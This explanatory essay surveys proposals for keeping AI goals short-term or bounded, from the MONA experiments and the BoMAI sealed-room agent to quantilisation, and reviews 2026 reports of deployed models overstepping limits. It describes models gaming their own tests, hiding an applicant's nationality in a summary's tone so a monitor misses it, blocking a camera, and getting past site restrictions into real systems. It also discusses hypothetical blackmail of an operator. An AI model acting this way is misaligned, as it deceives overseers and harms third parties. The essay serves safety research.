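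The supervisor could try to predict that propaganda is coming without predicting its content. Ngo asks how the supervisor would then know that the propaganda isn't part of what makes the book sell. Predictions too vague to reproduce the propaganda are probably also too vague for training an AI to build a rocket, because the supervisor has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

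The story is a little strained, since a reader who expects propaganda is usually harder to persuade. Ngo's dilemma is stronger, but a supervisor could avoid it by refusing to approve any action whose purpose it does not understand, and accepting that the AI will be less capable as a result.

### Replies from Shah, Hubinger and Christiano

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed with Ngo that myopic training probably wouldn't lead to myopic cognition, and did not consider myopic cognition one of its main benefits. He liked myopic training because small errors in approval are much less likely than small errors in reward to favour a catastrophe. If an AI gets a point for every berry it collects, it can always collect more by gaining power. A supervisor who sees it trying to take over the world for the sake of berries will disapprove, and the AI will learn to stop. Shah also mentioned a boat-racing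 AI that went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging its individual actions would not have approved of this.

Ngo answered that a person who notices the bad behaviour could just as well penalise it through the reward. He also thought that a supervisor who approves of whatever leads to more berries will end up approving of power. They agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they could, and gave the example that most people, without first working out the results, reject killing one person to save five with the organs. He also expected the supervisor to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps because other AIs would help judge. Ngo thought that once an AI had to find new strategies for hard tasks, its supervisor would have to go back to predicting outcomes.

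Shah's argument is persuasive for crude harms like the berry takeover, which almost anyone would recognise, but less persuasive for harms that a supervisor would not recognise even while watching them happen.

Ngo's novel example does not fit imitative amplification, a method Hubinger raised that trains an AI to copy the answer a person would give with help from many copies of the AI. Training scores the AI's answer only by how closely it matches the person's, not by its effects, so it does not reward manipulation. Ngo called this a reasonable point but did not expect the method to compete with other kinds of machine learning. Another participant asked why an AI trained this way would think about how to imitate the person instead of adopting the person's goals. Hubinger cared much more about myopic cognition than about myopic training, because he hoped myopic cognition would prevent an AI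 from deceiving its trainers. He found it plausible that a non-myopic training method could produce such cognition.

In 2014, Christiano proposed agents that take the actions a supervisor would approve of. His call for training on real situations applies to these agents too, even if a supervisor carefully scores their actions in simulation.

### Google DeepMind's test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Shah was the senior author, and the researchers thank Ngo for conversations about the failures of myopia.

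MONA was designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions its designers would not want. On each step, the agent learns to maximise an immediate reward plus an approval reward, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer must not base this estimate on what the action led to. To isolate the effect of the short horizon, the researchers gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same feedback. The only difference was that ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

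In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

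In another experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always indicated the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $355 a year more than they spent. When the application described them as Welsh, the agent's summary cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and when the researchers changed Welsh to English, it cited an "extremely low margin". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected anything. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its performance stayed about the same when the researchers changed the stated nationality.

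The concealment did not depend on the penalty. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect that it tended to avoid the subject before this training began, so results like these depend partly on a model's earlier behavior.

The last experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from data released by Google DeepMind. A neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time, and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also stopped an agent from blocking the camera when it already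 did so at the start of training.

MONA lowers performance somewhat, because an agent that doesn't optimise for the total reward will generally get less of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the danger is still too limited to justify the loss of performance.

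### How much of Ngo's case this answers

The experiments partly answer Ngo's concern about manipulation. An overseer who does not observe outcomes can prevent some multi-step tricks without recognising them, and the AI can still learn something useful. But Ngo was right that letting outcomes influence approval is dangerous. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the hacking returned.

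A better predictor can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market to judge the summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. This is very close to Ngo's dilemma about the novel. The researchers' solution is for the overseer to approve only actions whose purpose it can understand, which means giving up moves like Move 37. No experiment has yet tested Ngo's example of the novel, where a supervisor has to imagine a long work and may be swayed by what it imagines.

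MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. A model can write code that recognises the expected tests and simply returns the right answers, or flatter a user in one reply. Each step must therefore be too small for the AI to do unacceptable damage, which may severely limit a very capable system.

The experiments mostly don't test how hard it is to foresee consequences. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the main grid experiments the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved well. They prove that if approval equals the true long-run value of each action, MONA finds the best possible policy, which is Ngo's equivalence in reverse. They also prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. So the supervisor need not be better at the task than the agent, as Ngo had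 suggested, but it must accurately judge how well it would do itself after each action.

Heath tried a less convenient kind of approval on the grid, using simple classifiers that learned to estimate whether a move was part of intended or hacking behaviour. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. This fits Ngo's worry that good approval is hard to produce, but the evidence is weak. That run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack.

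MONA does not refute Ngo's argument about whether myopic training keeps an AI's goals small. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in a blog post that they want agents' long-term plans to follow strategies humans can predict, so they are not trying to remove such plans. The MONA paper also acknowledges that the method only removes an incentive to hack, and that a model might still pursue hacks that its training did not directly encourage. None of the experiments measured whether an agent cared about anything beyond its episode.

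MONA's kind of approval might even encourage large-scale goals. Carlsmith argues that training an AI to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after the episode, even if the training uses short episodes designed to induce long-term optimisation. An overseer gives this kind of feedback when they approve a chief executive's decision today because of its expected effects in ten years. Approving only of progress on a small task avoids that pressure, but does not teach the AI to run a company.

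Ngo rejected only the training method. He wrote in his conclusion that training agents "which aren't long-term consequentialists is a different thing" and would need other approaches and insights.

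## Can an AI be confined to bounded tasks?

Developers might give an AI a task with a narrow scope, a deadline and a set of permitted means, instead of shortening the feedback. Kokotajlo doubted that a narrow task would be enough. In the comments on Ngo's draft, he imagined a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach Reno, Nevada. The car would still have a reason to take over other people's computers, because the extra computing power would give it a tiny chance of arriving sooner.

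Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, replied that such a car is unbounded because it pursues any gain, however improbable. Kokotajlo was considering the car's goal, which is modest, while Tallinn was considering how far the car would go to achieve it.

Suppose the car values reaching Reno on time at 1 and everything else at 0. It succeeds 99.9% of the time if it drives normally, and 99.9001% of the time if it steals computers to help it drive. A car that maximises its chance of success will steal the computers, even though its goal is small. A bounded goal therefore doesn't guarantee bounded effort. Ngo's coffee drinker, who never thinks of ordering ten cups, is bounded in both ways. A designer who can't count on an AI having that attitude could either limit how hard it tries, or let it try as hard as it can and make sure that nothing outside the job helps it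 succeed.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put no limit on how hard their agent tries. An agent that maximises reward does best if it controls whatever delivers the reward and removes anyone who could interfere, and they designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) to avoid this danger. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains how the danger would arise with AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI would come to believe, correctly, that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it could then find a way to take over the world and control that key, it would.

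BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn nothing. If an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 40, BoMAI loses up to 60 points of reward.

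BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can affect the rest of the world only through the operator, who is behind a locked door and can't act outside until it opens. By then, all the episode's rewards are final. BoMAI might be clever enough to take over a government, but the takeover would come too late to increase its reward. Ngo made the same argument about an agent that cares only about the next hour, and in BoMAI's case the locked door enforces the time limit.

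BoMAI has to learn all this, however. It starts with a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the reply and reward that will follow each action. It updates their probabilities as evidence arrives, and at the start of each episode it adopts the most probable one and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of calling the mentor is

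p = min(1, η · IG)

where IG is how much BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor's episode and η is a constant. BoMAI begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn and calls the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They suspect it would do far better, because no person learns everything that their observations could teach them.

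This proof assumes that the collection of models includes a true model of the world and that BoMAI considers the mentor's actual way of choosing actions. To be sure of this, BoMAI has to consider something like every possible computer program. It is impossible to build because it would have to simulate the entire world, along with a great many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the simple theoretical method for playing games like chess that came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero.

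### Why the room is not enough

Two models can both fit everything BoMAI has seen and still give it different motives, which can lead to different behaviour after training. In one model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in the other it is the number the computer stores in memory. Both models predict equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second, BoMAI might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the stored number.

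Cohen and colleagues solve this by having BoMAI assign higher initial probability to models that use less memory. A model's initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode. With β = 0.1, a model that needs three more cells than another starts out a thousand times less probable, other things being equal. Since nothing passes through the walls during an episode, an accurate model can leave the outside world unchanged until the episode ends. A model in which BoMAI's actions affect its reward by changing the outside world has to keep track of more things at once.

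The safety theorem's second assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model of this dangerous kind needs more memory than a true one. If so, the probability that BoMAI eventually and permanently stops using dangerous models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer. As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of simple simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This is some support for the general idea, but those agents are far simpler than programs that model a room, a human being and everything outside.

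The guarantee is also weak because it holds only "eventually". The theorem sets no limit on how many episodes that takes, and the system might be dangerous before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, but they acknowledge they haven't proved it.

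BoMAI still has an incentive to seek power inside the room. It does best by giving the operator a convincing answer, even if that answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error. When one of BoMAI's proposals turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go in, hear a new proposal, and ask for the best argument against it in the next episode. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it. They answer that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat and keeps calm, but an operator who does nothing also can't use anything beneficial from the episode, such as a cure for a disease.

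The 2021 paper keeps this design and describes variants for different uses. Both papers present BoMAI as an exception to instrumental convergence, because it could be extremely intelligent and still have no use for power over the world. I think this claim holds in theory, given their assumptions.

The main gap between BoMAI and Ngo's proposal is that Cohen and colleagues could write BoMAI's goal into its definition, whereas developers who train a neural network on rewards within an episode can't be sure that its goals will be limited to that episode.

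### Limiting how hard an AI tries

The other approach is to limit how much effort the AI puts into a task. One could program the car driving to Reno to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. But the plan that uses stolen computers also meets that threshold, and the rule gives the car no reason to prefer normal driving.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, a method for choosing actions, in the mid-2010s. Ngo cites it as an attempt to make AIs less agentic. The designer starts with a distribution of actions they trust, such as the things human drivers do. The AI ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each was in the original distribution. With q = 0.01, a self-driving car would drive like someone in the best 1% of human drivers. People almost never hijack computers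 to shorten a drive, so the car would almost never do so either.

Taylor's guarantee follows in one line. Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Throwing away all but a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of whatever remains by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. For any harm h(a) that is zero or more,

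Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a) h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01 the factor is 100, so if a human driver's choice leads to disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser's does so at most one time in 10,000. The bound holds without anyone listing the possible harms in advance, which makes it much more useful than a set of prohibitions.

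However, the guarantee covers only one choice at a time, and over a thousand such choices the bound on the chance of disaster rises to about 10%. The guarantee also gets weaker as the task gets harder. If only one in a billion human attempts at a theorem would succeed, a quantiliser needs a q of around one in a billion to succeed reliably, and the factor becomes a billion. The quantiliser is then close to an ordinary maximiser. Quantilisation answers Tallinn's complaint about the car, but limiting the AI's effort also limits its ability, and Ngo wanted a highly capable AI.

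### Dividing the work, or removing the agent

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that people could get the benefits of AGI without building any single agent with broad goals. In his proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and some of them develop new systems. A program that improves driving software needs information about roads and driving errors, but nothing in that work trains it to buy more processors for itself.

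Ngo doubted that systems trained one task at a time could replace a chief executive, just as he doubted that Gleave's narrow AIs could. He expected an AI in that job to generalise from other work. AI companies have since mostly trained general models and used each for many different jobs, which is closer to what Ngo expected. Drexler could still be right that bounded systems are possible, but the economic pressure towards agents makes anyone less likely to choose them.

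Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would go further and build AI that is not an agent at all. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain what it observes and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals of its own. That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build it. The AI's developers would have to avoid rewarding it for the effects of its answers, or it might become like Kokotajlo's world-simplifying predictor.

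Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. This partly answers the objection that someone will connect a brilliant question-answerer to an ambitious agent, because here the question-answerer restrains the agent. But someone could still use it to help an ambitious agent, and the guardrail depends on accurate estimates for actions unlike any it has seen.

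### Rules for deployed models

Developers of today's models also try to set bounds in writing. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, contained a rule called "No other objectives". Under this rule, a model could pursue only goals that followed from its instructions and the Spec. It could not adopt others, such as self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources, as ends in themselves. The same version required a model working autonomously to keep to an agreed scope, which covered its permitted subgoals and side effects.

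This is very close to a ban on the goals Ngo worried about, though it would also forbid small goals that nobody asked for. OpenAI also describes the rule as a public commitment that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The rule states OpenAI's aim, but training may not achieve it. The early and late versions of o3 broke explicit promises, for example, although they came from a run without safety training.

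### When Claude met a restriction

Ngo expected an agent with a context-bound goal to give up, just as the person with the cup would, when it met a strange obstacle. In October 2026 there was some evidence of how a deployed model handles more ordinary obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude went beyond what it was allowed to do. In some, it exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it reached data that a site had restricted or got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

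These cases look more like Kokotajlo's car than like the person with the cup. When something blocked its assignment, Claude looked for another route instead of stopping to report the problem. But they are an imperfect test of Ngo's claim, which was about drastic changes of context. A restricted web page is an everyday nuisance that plenty of people would also try to get around.

A more serious set of incidents comes closer to testing whether an AI can be confined to bounded tasks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The context of the models' exercise had therefore changed greatly, from a simulation to other people's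 computers.

Anthropic later edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The model at least partly noticed the change of context, but that was not enough to make it stop. In some of the original incidents, however, models tried to stop the task, as Ngo would have predicted.

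None of this is evidence of large-scale goals. According to Anthropic, the models stayed on their exercises, did not try to coordinate with other agents and did not conceal what they had done. They persisted beyond the permitted means, but in pursuit of a small goal. This is less damaging to Ngo's proposal than if a model had used its access to gain lasting influence. But the behavior does count against his hope that an AI's errors would be roughly limited to the scale of its tasks, because an exercise that should have affected nobody led to intrusions into real systems.

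Anthropic responded partly by restricting what its models can reach. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model's attempts to escape its test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Like BoMAI's door, these measures work from outside the model and do not depend on the model stopping on its own.
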